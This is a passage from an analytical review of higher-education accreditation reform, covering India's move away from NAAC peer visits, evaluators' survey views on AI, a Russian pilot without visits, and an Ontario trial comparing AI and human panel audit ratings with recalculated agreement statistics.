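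The delay has also left students with less protection than they had under peer visits, whatever the faults of those visits. Gupta claims that no university or college had received fresh accreditation for 2025–26 by July 2026. Principals in Kerala told The New Indian Express that NAAC's portal was shut and that institutions with expired grades could not get new ones. Under the December notice, grades that expired after 27 January 2024 remain valid until three months after the graded levels launch. A college that earned a five-year grade in early 2019 could therefore still be using it in late 2026, on evidence more than seven years old.

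### Corruption

Sahasrabudhe's main reason for ending visits was that they led to "complications" and concerns about credibility. Some of those concerns were about alleged crimes. ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report on college regulation (2026) links to an earlier story about ten arrests over alleged bribes to a NAAC team for an A++ grade. When an MP asked in December 2025 what the government was doing to prevent irregularities in accreditation, the ministry answered by describing the new system.

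A peer team has only a few members, and the college knows who they are by the time they arrive. They control a large share of the marks, and a top grade can bring the college more autonomy and money. A hundred strangers who each answer a few questions are much harder to find and bribe. India's University Grants Commission, which set up NAAC, makes a similar case for its own online portals. ANI's *UGC Unveils Unified Portal for 2(f), 12B Status to Boost Transparency* (2026) reports that the commission expects them to "reduce discretion".

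A visit can also mislead an honest panel. In September 2026 Nigeria's education minister said institutions would no longer be allowed to borrow academic staff, equipment or facilities to pass accreditation. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that he asked a committee to design a digital system that verifies staff and facilities continuously. Records collected all year are better at exposing this kind of deception than an inspection on a date the institution knows in advance.

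NAAC's removal of 847 assessors is weaker evidence of corruption than it may seem. An MP asked about it in August 2025 in a question about high grades obtained by unethical means. In its reply, the Ministry of Education's *Accreditation of Higher Educational Institutes* (2025), the government called such removals routine and attributed these to a scrutiny that began in October 2023. It gave these reasons:

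- The assessor constantly declined visits.
- The assessor had made more visits than others.
- The assessor had not prepared and submitted reports as required.
- The assessor's entry in the database was incomplete.
- Fellow assessors or institutions had given feedback.

Bribery is not among the listed reasons, though the last one could cover complaints about misconduct. An unusually high number of visits might reflect favouritism in assigning them, or just an assessor's willingness to accept visits that others refused. The removals show that NAAC had managed its pool of assessors badly, but they are weak evidence of how many assessors took bribes.

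### Coverage and cost

About 40% of universities and 18% of colleges were accredited in July 2025, according to Sahasrabudhe. The figures vary by source. The Radhakrishnan committee counted 37% and 22% in September 2023, and NAAC gave 45% and 25% in September 2026. Two months later NAAC's new chairman, Nageshwar Rao, put universities at 50%, according to The New Indian Express's *Only 50 per cent universities in the country are accredited*. In all three college figures, at least three in four colleges were unaccredited.

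NAAC aims to accredit more than 90% of institutions within five years. The Hitavada's *NEP implementation status* (2026) reports 1,289 universities and 48,246 colleges on the government's register for 2023–24. Meeting the target would therefore mean accrediting roughly 44,600 institutions, or about 8,900 a year. NAAC had completed 16,915 accreditations in total by September 2023.

If each visit takes three reviewers two days, not counting travel or writing, universal visits would take about 53,000 reviewer-days a year. If the 847 removed assessors were around a fifth of the pool, as the MP's question suggested, roughly 3,400 remained, and each would spend about 16 days a year on visits. This is a very rough estimate, since NAAC may have recruited more assessors since. That would be a heavy load for people with other jobs, many of whom were already declining visits, and somebody would have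 to pay for the travel. Universal visits would be possible but expensive and hard to staff, which seems to be the best argument for replacing them.

It is a weaker explanation of why coverage is low now. An earlier official committee consulted more than 250 institutions and attributed the low numbers mainly to fear of failure, the complexity of the process and a lack of assured incentives. Many institutions had also heard that an easier pass/fail system was coming and preferred to wait for it. EdexLive's *Seven of Odisha's 17 public universities have no valid NAAC accreditation* (2026) points to staff shortages. The state's public universities had at least 1,435 vacant teaching posts, and most colleges reportedly had no regular principal to oversee the paperwork.

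A simpler form and a lower threshold would deal with several of these obstacles even if the visits stayed. Ending visits would help once many more institutions apply and NAAC can't find enough reviewers. It wouldn't help a college with no principal, which would still have to compile its documents and would then be judged on them alone.

### Inconsistent panels

Supporters of the reform also complain that the old assessments were subjective. The Radhakrishnan report describes an unexplained gap between the scores based on institutions' data and the scores for qualitative criteria. This could mean that peer teams were erratic or corrupt, but it could equally mean that the data were wrong and the teams noticed. The report says the gap sometimes arises because institutions do not complete the validation of their data convincingly, and it suggests letting peer teams re-examine disputed figures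 during the visit. This would use the visit to correct the documents, which is close to the opposite of what NAAC announced.

Institutions also complained about the document checks. NAAC used outside contractors to validate data, had very little involvement in that work, and sometimes did not properly understand what the contractors sent back. The reform keeps the document-based part of the old system and gives it more weight.

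To measure how much panels disagree, an agency would have to send two panels separately to the same college, give them the same evidence and compare the ratings they gave before talking to each other. The Ministry of Education committee proposed a similar test for the crowd, in which two random groups would validate the same item of data, but not for panels. A gap between document scores and visit scores does not measure how much panels disagree with each other.

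Some disagreement between panels is likely, since even the six reviewers on one panel at Nakhon Si Thammarat took a long time to agree. Software that applies one rule everywhere treats all colleges alike even when the rule is bad, so its consistency doesn't show that its ratings are accurate.

### What a visit adds

The Radhakrishnan report's own summary of good practice abroad gives visits a substantial role. Agencies there look at exam scripts and interview students on site to gauge what the students have learned. They measure satisfaction with surveys and often check the results through anonymous interviews that the university cannot interfere with.

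A questionnaire generated from a college's documents covers only what the college claims. The college whose nursing students did not know they could appeal a grade claims to have an appeals policy on its website, so the software generates a question about whether the policy is there, and the respondents look and say yes. The college never claimed that its nursing students knew about the policy, so the questionnaire includes no question about that, though an interviewer might ask one.

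The choice of respondents also matters. The committee's list of possible respondents began with students and included alumni, staff and employers. In July 2025, Sahasrabudhe mentioned retired vice-chancellors, faculty, industry figures, NGO representatives and administrators, though he may not have been giving a complete list. If students are left out, the check loses the people most likely to know whether a course is actually taught. A retired vice-chancellor from another state may know nothing about the college beyond what is on its website.

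With the right respondents, though, a survey could do better than a visit in some ways. A college can choose and coach the dozen students who meet a panel, but it would have far more trouble coaching several thousand, any of whom might get a confidential questionnaire. Students may also write things they would not say in a room down the corridor from their lecturers. A random survey of a college's own students, with a few open questions, could work about as well as the group interview, although a visit would be better for checking whether the laboratory has working equipment.

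### Gaming the documents

A document-only review is easier to game when the college under review writes the documents, as it does with policies, committee minutes and improvement plans. Fabricating several years of minutes used to take real work and often left contradictions that a careful reader could catch. Generative AI can produce such minutes in an afternoon, with consistent names and dates. Honest colleges will use the same tools to write up what they really did, so detecting AI-written text would not much help a reviewer who needs to know whether the meetings took place.

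Examination boards, banks and journals hold other records, which a college can't rewrite with a chatbot. The government's annual university ranking relies heavily on submitted data, and checking it against outside records can partly correct for this. EdexLive's *NIRF Rankings 2026 Still Awaited* (2026) cites a report that the 2026 assessment had flagged a substantial number of retracted research papers. The ministry has not said whether this is why the rankings are late. A retracted paper looks like research output on a college's own list, but comparing the list with publishers' records exposes it, and software is well suited to that task.

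Sahasrabudhe himself told Tiwari that beyond the top 200 to 300 institutions in the ranking, "the authenticity of the data submitted becomes uncertain". Basic accreditation is meant for tens of thousands of institutions, most of them well outside that group. He expects the shared database to make the data more reliable, and it may remove many innocent errors, since institutions now submit similar figures to several agencies. But an institution that submits its data only once can still submit false figures.

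The crowd check can also go wrong. The Radhakrishnan report proposes drawing alumni at random from data the institution provides, so a college could leave out graduates who are likely to complain. It also proposes basing each respondent's reputation on whether their answers match the final, expert-validated score for an item. If 90 people confirm that a laboratory works because they have no reason to doubt it, and ten who have used it say it doesn't, the ten will get worse reputations unless the expert investigates.

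Colleges can already buy help preparing for the new system, although it has not launched. In September 2025 NAAC's *Basic (Binary) Accreditation Framework (BAF) & Maturity Based Graded Levels (MBGL) Accreditation* (2025) warned institutions about unauthorised consultancy and seminars on the new methods. Business Standard's *Ahead of NIRF 2026, Edhitch launches diagnostic framework for Indian higher education* (2026), a company press release, advertises a diagnostic application for the pass/fail regime, although colleges were still waiting for the detailed metrics a month later. Such advice can be honest, but a fixed list of 40 to 55 parameters gives consultants a clear target. Publishing the benchmarks, as NAAC (2023) decided to do in its manual for universities under the old system, makes that target even clearer. Secret benchmarks would be unfair to colleges, so an agency probably has to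 accept some of this preparation and check a few things that colleges cannot prepare for.

### Other ways to reduce corruption

A bribe to a peer team is only worth paying if the college can reach the right people and the marks they give aren't later changed. In August 2022 auditors spent four days at NAAC and examined 10 to 15 institutions' files in detail. They recommended a larger pool of experts, a more transparent way of assigning self-evaluation reports to coordinators, and logs of every change during data validation, team selection and the declaration of results. These steps would make corruption harder without ending visits. NAAC could also choose each team at random and tell the college who is on it as late as possible. The government said in August 2025 that NAAC had tightened its procedures over the previous six months, but did not say which of these steps, if any, NAAC had taken.

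The southern state of Andhra Pradesh may combine the two methods. Its plan concerns affiliation, the permission a university gives a college to teach for its degrees, but the problem is similar. Of the state's 1,026 private degree colleges, 997 have no NAAC accreditation. According to ETV Bharat, a state committee proposed that AI compare colleges' annual reports with attendance data, admissions and exam results to find discrepancies. Each year officials would also choose some colleges by lottery and inspect them in person. The Radhakrishnan committee likewise recommended that experts verify a smaller sample of data, in person or online, however rigorous the crowd check was.

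For basic accreditation, random inspection looks better than visiting everyone or no one. If NAAC inspected a random 5% of its 44,600 target institutions each year, it would make about 2,200 visits, a quarter of what universal visits would need. An institution would have roughly a 26% chance of being inspected at least once during a six-year accreditation cycle. That is not high, but Sahasrabudhe has spoken of withdrawing accreditation for up to five years over false data, which should make many colleges hesitate to submit it. Inspectors could still take bribes, but a favourable report that contradicted the exam and attendance records would give someone a reason to question it. The inspections would also let NAAC estimate how often its document check passes a college that ought to fail.

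## What evaluators and agencies say in surveys

Boards, ministries and agency heads produced the policies and plans discussed so far. The people who read the files and sit on the panels have had less say, but a few researchers have now asked them about AI. Most of these studies measure whether people already use AI, and some also measure which uses they would accept. It is harder to find out whether they would prefer a human panel with AI support or a review carried out by AI. Their own use of AI doesn't show which they prefer, because a reviewer may use a chatbot every week and still want people to judge her own university.

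### What they already do

The Estonian agency HAKA has the most direct figures on accreditation reviewers. Dolgopolova reports that of the 79 experts who responded, 20 never used AI, 21 used it rarely, 29 sometimes, six often and three very often. Just over half used it rarely or never. The experts came from Estonia and abroad, and some worked in general, vocational or continuing education. The poster with the results doesn't give the wording of the question, so an expert who used AI only to tidy up emails could have answered "sometimes". It also doesn't give the number of experts HAKA invited.

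Agencies themselves seem to have moved more slowly. Georgia's agency, the National Center for Educational Quality Enhancement (NCEQE), set out to study 52 full members of ENQA, and 18 answered its survey. *Prospects for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Educational Quality Assurance* reports that six of the 18 used AI, mainly ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and that the other 12 planned to adopt it.

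Only three agencies used AI in external reviews. HAKA was testing it for recording council decisions and drafting minutes. ZEvA, a German agency, used it to analyse the text of universities' self-evaluation reports, and NOKUT, the Norwegian agency, used it to screen programmes for accreditation. Unlike drafting minutes, screening happens before people make the decision, and its influence depends on how closely anyone looks at programmes the software doesn't flag. NOKUT was also the only respondent with formal rules on AI. That finding is probably out of date, because many agencies have published policies since 2025.

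If none of the 34 agencies that didn't answer used AI, the share of users would be 12% rather than 33%. Agencies with an AI project had more reason to reply, since NCEQE's questionnaire, *AI Adoption by Educational Quality Assurance Agencies*, is largely about why an agency adopted AI, where it uses it and where the benefits are clearest. NCEQE also asked how far employees had embraced AI, but whoever filled in the form for the agency answered on their behalf.

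*Using AI for quality assurance processes in higher education* (Ali, 2026), a master's thesis written in cooperation with FIBAA, examines that agency through eleven interviews of about an hour each. Ali invited two people to each interview and also observed two reviews from the first documents to the final evaluation conference. Several project managers used Copilot to improve their wording or draft emails, and some used AI to summarise long self-evaluation reports. They said they checked the output, and nobody reported relying on AI for a judgement.

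One participant, though, had used AI to check a recent change in the law, a question that would normally have gone to the agency's experts. Ali counts this as analytical support, but it is also a small case of AI replacing a person's work. People who say they use AI only as an assistant may be thinking of the report they are writing and overlooking the colleagues they would otherwise have consulted.

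Reviewers of grants and journal articles also give expert judgements, usually on documents alone. The Latvian Council of Science (2025) surveyed the foreign experts who assess its grant applications, and 262 of the 428 invited responded, a good response for this kind of survey. Of these experts, 43% used AI in their own research. Most users said it had made their work somewhat easier, and 18% said it had really made it easier. Asked whether they provide a reference when they use AI in scientific work, 34% said never. Several explained that they use it only for proofreading. If accreditation reviewers think the same way, many will leave proofreading off a disclosure form without meaning to hide anything.

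The best figures on reviewing itself come from IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey of reviewers in the physical sciences. Of 348 respondents, 113 had used AI to support their reviewing. The most common use, reported by 73 people, was to improve the grammar and flow of a finished review. Forty-six had used AI to summarise the article, and six had uploaded a full article and asked for a report.

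IOP does not allow AI in peer review, according to the publisher's statement on the survey, *Reviewers increasingly divided on the use of generative AI in peer review* (Holst, 2025). Respondents may have used AI for journals with looser rules, so the 32% is not necessarily a rate of rule-breaking.

### What they would accept

At FIBAA, people's views of AI depended heavily on their role in a review. Ali grouped the interviews as follows:

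| Group | Interviews | Where AI would help | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive leadership and division managers | 3 | Finding trends across past reports, staying competitive | Unclear rules, loss of human authority |
| Project managers | 5 | Checking that documents are complete, reducing workload | Imprecise output that needs extra checking |
| Members of the decision committee, who also serve as experts | 1 | Summaries arranged by criterion | Loss of the final judgement |
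| A client that already uses AI heavily | 1 | A quicker review, with AI checking documents first | Not knowing where the agency used AI |
| A client with moderate experience of AI | 1 | Less administration | Less human contact, a less valuable review |

Every group welcomed AI's help with documents, but none wanted it to take over the evaluative judgement. The committee members opposed this most firmly. One argued that quality is a matter of assessment as well as facts, and that AI alone cannot deliver an assessment. But the committee's view comes from a single interview, probably with two people, so it does not establish what accreditation committees in general think.

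The project managers had more experience to draw on. Several had tried using AI for comparisons, such as finding overlaps between study programmes, and got well-written text that missed the distinctions they cared about. These were general-purpose tools, and the thesis includes no technical test of them. The failures are a good reason to check any such comparisons Copilot produces, but they don't show what a system built for the purpose could do.

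Some staff also worried about speed. A senior project manager said that if something so valuable took two months instead of nine, it would feel "slightly wrong". Another recalled institutions that were proud of having got through a long and difficult process. These are weak reasons to keep a review slow, because if a faster panel read the same evidence and reached the same findings, the college would have its answer seven months earlier. The worry has more force if teachers and managers at the college would have used those months to discuss their own problems.

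One participant admitted to subconsciously rating text slightly lower after recognising it as AI-written. The same bias could count against a college even if nobody at the agency uses AI. Colleges that write in a second language have good reason to polish their reports with a chatbot, and might be marked down for it. Panels may reasonably ask whether a college thought about its problems or only expanded a few bullet points, but they would learn more from asking its staff than from the report's style.

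The Latvian council's grant reviewers were less accepting of AI the closer the task came to judgement. Of the respondents, 14% said AI was never acceptable for proofreading, 26% said the same of summaries of a project or publication, and 74% said it of "writing reviews". Some may have taken the last item to mean review articles, since it appears in a list of scientific tasks. General hostility to AI does not explain the pattern, because 62% agreed at least partly that AI tools are permissible in scientific work. A more serious limitation is the mix of respondents, half of whom had assessed projects in the sciences and over a third in engineering, but only 8% in the social sciences and 7% in the humanities.

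When the Latvian Council of Science asked the same reviewers whether it should regulate AI in applications and project reports, 83% said yes. According to the council's summary, a majority also supported rules for AI in evaluation.

At ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, an AI tool emailed reviewers optional suggestions on reviews they had already submitted. For example, a reviewer who doubted that a paper suited the conference received a suggestion to explain why. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate. Many of these reviewers build AI systems for a living, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain their resistance.

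An agency could copy this arrangement fairly easily. If a panel had written "partially met" for requirement 5.6, on the publication and use of academic policies, without giving a reason, the tool would prompt it to name the evidence it relied on, and the panel would add the interview with the two nursing students. The software is less likely to influence the rating because the panel has already decided it. The panel also has a reason to cooperate, since a clearer explanation will help if the college appeals.

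HAKA's experts most often named accuracy as a risk (64%), followed by confidentiality (52%), bias (44%), ethics (39%) and governance (29%). These concerns may partly explain why people hesitate to use AI. A secure platform would help with confidentiality but not with accuracy. About 50 of the 79 experts named accuracy and only 20 never used AI, so at least 30 must have used it despite worrying about its accuracy.

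### The question nobody asked

None of these studies asked respondents to choose between AI as an assistant and AI as a replacement. NCEQE asked agencies about their use of AI, their plans and their obstacles. HAKA's poster includes the phrase "human ownership" but gives no figure for it. Ali asked open questions, and no group argued for automating the judgement. That is informative, but people seldom propose automating their own work, so it doesn't show that they would reject the option if offered it.

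IOP came closest when it asked reviewers to imagine they had co-authored a paper that someone else was reviewing. 57% said they would be unhappy if that reviewer used AI to write the report, and 42% if the reviewer used AI to augment it. The difference suggests that reviewers distinguish between help and substitution, though many disliked even the help. But "write" could mean that the reviewer read the paper, reached a verdict and had AI put it into words, or that the reviewer never opened the paper, and only the second clearly replaces the reviewer's judgement.

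The best-known result of the IOP survey is less helpful because it groups together different expectations. Asked what impact generative AI would have on peer review, 41% of respondents expected a positive one, 37% a negative one, and 22% a neutral one or none. The 41% could include both reviewers who expect better grammar and reviewers who expect to be replaced and welcome it. The neutral group had been 36% a year earlier, and nearly all of the shift was towards a positive view. Because opinion changed this much in a year, any survey of this kind, including the Latvian one from early 2025, may already be out of date.

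A better survey would describe one case in detail. For requirement 5.6, respondents could choose between a panel that reads every course outline, a panel that gets an AI-made list of outlines that lack a link to the appeals policy, and an AI rating that stands unless somebody objects. The survey should give the cost, waiting time and likely error rate of each option, because respondents' preferences probably depend on them. A principal in Kerala whose college cannot renew an expired grade might prefer an automated check this year to a panel visit at some unknown date, while a well-known university with a valid accreditation has little reason to choose the automated check.

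Such a survey should also go to students and to the colleges under review. Ali interviewed two clients. None of the accreditation studies reports students' views separately, although students lose most if a weak programme passes. They might care a lot about having somebody to talk to on the day of the visit, or only about getting the right verdict.

### A Russian pilot without visits

Bolotov and Motova (2026), in *Assistant or Judge*, hypothesize that AI cannot replace an expert in judging the quality and relevance of sources or in making the final decision about educational quality, but they do not survey anyone about this. The full article, in the Russian journal Университетское управление: практика и анализ (2025), describes a pilot called "top accreditation" at the National Centre for Public Accreditation, where Motova works.

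The pilot is open only to universities that do very well in rankings. For each broad subject group, the agency converts a university's position in eight rankings into grades and combines the best five. A university with the grades A, D, C, B, A, C, B and B would be judged on two As and three Bs. Only subject groups in the top league qualify, about 7% of those that Russian universities offered in 2025.

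Software then collects information from the university's website, where Russian law requires universities to publish details of their programmes, staff, finances and facilities in a machine-readable form. Large language models look up relevant documents and help write an analytical report. The university doesn't write a self-evaluation report, and no panel visits it. Experts check the analysis and decide whether to grant accreditation. Six universities received this accreditation in the first year, and by July 2025 it covered 204 programmes in fields from engineering to music.

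Bolotov and Motova present this as AI supplementing experts, which is a fair description of the final decision. But the pilot also removes two stages that people used to carry out, writing the self-evaluation and visiting the university, and there AI replaces them. Like NAAC's planned document checks, the procedure could easily miss the two nursing students.

University representatives and experts who had been through a review without a visit proposed allowing personal contact between the two sides to clarify facts in the report. They also wanted reviewers to consider how a university achieved its results, as well as what it achieved. Because it comes from direct experience, this feedback is perhaps the most useful evidence in the article. It would be stronger if Bolotov and Motova had said how they collected the feedback, how many people gave it and whether anyone preferred the new arrangement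 as it was.

The pilot can't test the hypothesis. A test would require experts and an AI system to decide separately on a mix of strong and weak programmes, and someone to then check which decisions were right. With only top-ranked universities in the pool, both the experts and the AI system would probably approve almost every programme.

Bolotov and Motova argue that quality is a subjective concept, so any assessment of it depends on an expert's knowledge and experience. They say experts can doubt, hold an emotional dialogue to confirm or refute facts, choose between values when there is no right answer, and ask the right questions. In their view, AI cannot replace these experts, just as it cannot replace a sommelier judging wine.

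The sommelier comparison is an argument against the pilot's design. A sommelier tastes the wine, while software can only read a description of it. But in top accreditation, the experts mostly read a report that software helped to write, based on sources the software can also read. The comparison would suit a site visit much better, as would the points about dialogue and asking questions.

This objection does not affect their other main point. Before the software runs, experts have to choose which rankings to include, how to divide them into leagues and how many results to count. Bolotov and Motova acknowledge that these choices can change the outcome, and that a university missing from the rankings may be placed in a low league because it lacks data, not because it teaches badly. An automated rating therefore contains human judgements even if nobody reviews the result. It makes sense to ask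 who made those judgements and whether a university can challenge them.

### How far to trust people who are judging their own role

If AI takes over their work, evaluators could lose influence over other institutions, standing among colleagues and, in some systems, a fee. A sceptic could therefore dismiss their support for human judgement as self-interest.

The FIBAA interviews give this objection some support. Project managers, who have too much paperwork, wanted AI to do it. Managers, who worry about competitors, saw AI as a competitive advantage. Committee members, who make the final decision, insisted that people must make it, a position Ali calls "authority protection". But expertise would produce much the same pattern, since people usually know their own work best. Committee members may resist automating borderline decisions because they have seen how hard those are.

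The views of people who would gain from automation, or at least lose nothing, help separate the two explanations. The IOP respondents answered one set of questions as authors. An author thinking about her own paper isn't protecting her role as a reviewer, and she would probably like a faster report. Yet 57% would be unhappy to get one written by AI, so a wish to protect their role is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence is limited because the same people are also reviewers and may have answered partly out of loyalty to that role. Authors also have their own interests, such as not having a paper rejected by software that misread it.

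Similarly, the second FIBAA client valued direct guidance and personal communication, even though it stood to save time and administrative work. However, this is only one interview, and a client also benefits if its quality seal looks hard to earn.

In the IOP survey, 48% of junior researchers expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 34% of senior researchers. This difference doesn't show which group is right. Senior researchers have more status to protect, but they have also written and received more reviews, so they may be better at recognizing superficial ones.

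Other sources have an interest in favouring AI. An agency that adopts it may be able to handle more reviews with the same staff. Motova works for the agency that runs the Russian pilot, and Ali depended on FIBAA for access to its staff and procedures. IOP wants clearer standards and suggests tools built into publishers' review systems, which IOP, as a publisher, would be well placed to provide. Discounting only the evaluators' views as self-interested would therefore bias the evidence towards automation.

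It seems better to sort the claims by how the speaker could know them. A project manager who says that a tool missed the differences between two programmes is reporting something she saw, and someone else can repeat the comparison. A committee member who says that AI cannot interpret quality is making a general claim about software that the committee has barely used. She has a stake in the answer, which is a reason to test her claim, but she may still be right.

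Evaluators' opinions also matter, even where they are mistaken about what AI can do, because agencies depend on people who can refuse to serve. NAAC found this when assessors kept declining visits. One IOP respondent would not submit papers to or review for any journal that allowed large language models anywhere in peer review. A few such refusals would make little difference, but losing a tenth of its experienced reviewers might lower the quality of an agency's work more than the software raised it. Other reviewers may stay only if they have less to read.

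An agency planning a trial of AI software could learn more from its reviewers' scepticism by asking for predictions than by running another opinion survey. Each reviewer would write down beforehand which requirements the software will rate wrongly and why. The predictions should be accurate if the reviewers know where the documents mislead, but little better than chance if they are mainly defending their role.

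## How AI ratings compare with those of human reviewers

Testing how well AI rates a college requires a trial in which people and software rate the same evidence. Belfer, Murgatroyd and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Institutional Quality-Assurance Audits*, report what they call the first systematic comparison of this kind, the Ontario trial in which an AI assistant and a human panel audited the same college. The two gave the same rating on 28 of 30 requirements. This agreement isn't strong support for letting AI do the rating, because the panel found very little wrong with the college and almost any method would have scored well on it.

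### One college, two sets of ratings

Three experienced reviewers carried out the audit in the usual way during the 2024–25 cycle. OCQAS also gave the college's documents to an assistant based on ChatGPT 4.1 with Deep Research, a mode in which the model consults many sources before answering. OCQAS asked it whether the college met, partially met or did not meet each standard. The prompt required reasons and suggested improvements for "partially meets" and an explanation for "does not meet", but no justification for "meets". This may have made "meets" the easiest answer, though the team reports no test of other prompts.

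The assistant produced its ratings independently of the panel but relied partly on evidence from the panel's work, so the two were not in the strict isolation that Belfer and colleagues describe. The panel interviewed staff, students and managers by video, software transcribed and summarised the conversations, and the assistant read the result. The panel also asked the college for further information, while the assistant could only note where documents were incomplete. The assistant therefore benefited from the questions reviewers chose to ask. For example, a reviewer who suspects that students don't know a policy will ask them about it, and the transcript will contain the answer. An audit without people would have no such transcript, so the trial tested how well AI rates evidence that people helped to collect.

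The ratings were as follows:

| | AI: met | AI: partially met |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: met | 27 | 0 |
| Panel: partially met | 2 | 1 |

Neither the panel nor the AI rated any requirement "not met". Both found a shortfall under requirement 5.2, in the standard on academic policies. The panel also found shortfalls under 5.8, in the same standard, and 3.4, in the standard on government requirements. The AI rated both of those requirements "met".

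### What 28 out of 30 means

The panel rated 27 of the 30 requirements "met" and three "partially met", so an assistant that answered "met" every time without reading any documents would have agreed with the panel on 27. The real assistant agreed on 28. This was probably more than luck, since an assistant that placed one "partially met" at random would have had only a 10% chance of choosing one of the panel's three. But it is a small advantage for a system that had read about 400 documents.

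Belfer and colleagues measured the agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. It came to 0.924, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they describe this as almost perfect. Cohen's kappa, which is more common, gives only about 0.47 for the same ratings, a value usually called moderate. Both statistics have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

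The observed agreement is 28 out of 30, or 0.933. The difference comes from how each statistic estimates chance.

Kappa adjusts the observed agreement for the agreement expected if each rater's ratings were distributed among the requirements at random. The panel rated 27 of the 30 requirements "met" and the AI rated 29 "met", so by chance both would rate 0.900 × 0.967 = 0.870 of them "met" and 0.100 × 0.033 = 0.003 "partially met". Chance agreement is therefore 0.873. Observed agreement is 0.933, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.873) ÷ (1 − 0.873), or about 0.47.

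AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on hard cases, and that there are few hard cases if nearly all the ratings fall into one category. Of the 60 pooled ratings, 56 are "met" (0.933) and four are "partially met" (0.067). With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.124. Observed agreement is also 0.933, so AC1 is (0.933 − 0.124) ÷ (1 − 0.124) = 0.924, the published value.

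The next table shows how both statistics would change if the AI had found more or fewer of the panel's three shortfalls and flagged nothing else. Belfer and colleagues published the 0.924, and the other values are calculated from their published ratings.

| Shortfalls the AI finds | Same rating | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 (actual result) | 28 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
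| 2 of 3 | 29 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

An assistant that always answered "met" would have an AC1 of 0.89, so a value of 0.92 is weak evidence that the assistant rates well. Using AC1 was still defensible, because it was designed to avoid a problem with kappa, which can be very low even when two careful raters agree on nearly everything. With so few shortfalls, kappa isn't reliable here either, because changing one rating could move it from 0.47 to 0 or to 0.78.

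The AI found one of the three shortfalls, and this count is more useful to an agency than either statistic. Three shortfalls are still too few to show much about how AI would do elsewhere. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of shortfalls the AI finds would run from about 1% to 91%.

Both errors were lenient, though, which affects how an agency might use the system. If OCQAS had sent a human reviewer only the shortfalls the AI proposed and accepted every "met" rating, the reviewer would have confirmed the correct finding on 5.2, but no one would have checked the other two shortfalls.

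### Why the AI missed two shortfalls

The panel and the AI agreed that the college had formal mechanisms for telling people what it expected of them. The panel also noticed that communication was inconsistent and that some teachers, programme coordinators and students lacked information they needed for their roles. As in the invented nursing case, the interviews revealed that the working system described in the documents didn't reach everyone.

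Belfer and colleagues suggest that the AI may have overlooked subtle cues, shifts of emphasis or direct comments because it had only transcripts of the interviews. If a coordinator hesitated before answering, the transcript would not show it, and even a better model would miss it. If she said outright that nobody had sent her the policy, her words were probably in the transcript. Either the AI overlooked them, which a better model could fix, or the summary left them out, which a full transcript could fix. OCQAS could find out which happened by searching the transcripts for the remarks the panel relied on, but the article doesn't mention such a search.

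### Agreeing for different reasons

The AI may also not have properly justified some of the 28 matching ratings. Belfer and colleagues print the panel's and the AI's texts on requirement 3.3, under which a college must have advisory committees that help keep its programmes relevant. The panel and the AI both chose "met".

The panel relied on interviews with committee members and teachers, programme reviews that recorded the committees' advice, and a scorecard that the college's board reviews every year. The AI cited a board document that lists the committees and says they meet at least twice a year. It then wrote that the committees' advice had influenced the curriculum, adding in brackets that the minutes contained few specifics but that "it's standard practice" for such discussions to lead to recommendations.

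This is an assumption about colleges in general, and an audit is supposed to find out whether it is true of this one. A human reviewer might make the same assumption, and the AI at least disclosed the gap, so an attentive reader could spot it. But the rating counts as a match in the statistics, just as it would if the AI had found the evidence. The article offers the passage as an example of the AI's detailed use of evidence, but it seems to better illustrate why an agency should check the reasons for a rating even when the AI and the human reviewers agree.

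### The time saved

Belfer and colleagues estimate that each panel member in the trial spent 62 hours going through the documents, or 186 hours for all three, while the AI took less than two hours. This makes the AI at least 31 times as fast as one reviewer.

The comparison leaves out some of the human work that the AI needed. Getting access to the college's files and sorting them by requirement took "significant additional staff hours", but the article gives no total. It also doesn't count any time spent checking the AI's report. The panel members saved no reading time because they read everything themselves. OCQAS might save some of the preparation time by asking colleges to sort their own files, but this would only move the work to the colleges.

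A study of a related task gives a better idea of the net saving. *Strong on the objective, divergent on the subjective* (2026), an abstract for the ISPOR Europe health economics conference in November 2026, compares AI with people in judging the quality of clinical trials. The AI route took 80 minutes, including independent human checking of each publication, and the human route took 310. The AI route was therefore about four times as fast, which is a large saving but much smaller than 31 times. A published trial is much shorter and tidier than a college's evidence, so checking would probably take up a larger share of the time in an audit.

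### One college and one agency

OCQAS, the agency that ran the pilot, also evaluated it. Three of the four researchers work for the agency, which had an interest in showing that its experiment was worthwhile. The researchers did publish the prompt and the full table of ratings, so others can recalculate the results. They conclude that AI should support panels rather than replace them.

A bigger problem is that the study used a single college. A college with tidy files and few shortfalls is the easiest test for an AI system. Belfer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for trials at different types of institution. Research on marking student essays suggests that the results could vary a lot. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between AI and human marks depended on the combination of model, prompt and university, and that no model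 or prompt worked best everywhere. It concluded that testing in a single context makes AI look readier for use than it is. Audits involve more kinds of evidence than essay marking, so there is little reason to expect AI ratings in audits to be less sensitive to context.

### Weak evidence is harder to rate

In *Can AI Evaluate Assessment?*, Green, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how AI ratings change as the material gets worse, which the Ontario trial couldn't do. They used reports in which degree programmes describe how they measure what students learn. American accreditors expect such evidence, and universities often rate the reports internally before an accreditor sees them. At James Madison University, where three of the four researchers work, rating about 120 reports a year used to take at least 1,000 hours of staff time.

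The team wrote a strong report for a fictional degree in Survival Studies, then made moderate and weak versions of it. The strong version had clear learning outcomes, measures that fitted them and a sensible improvement plan. The moderate version was vaguer. In the weak version, one outcome concerned the teachers instead of the students, the improvement plan included the sentence "We need to recruit better students," and key information about the measures was missing.

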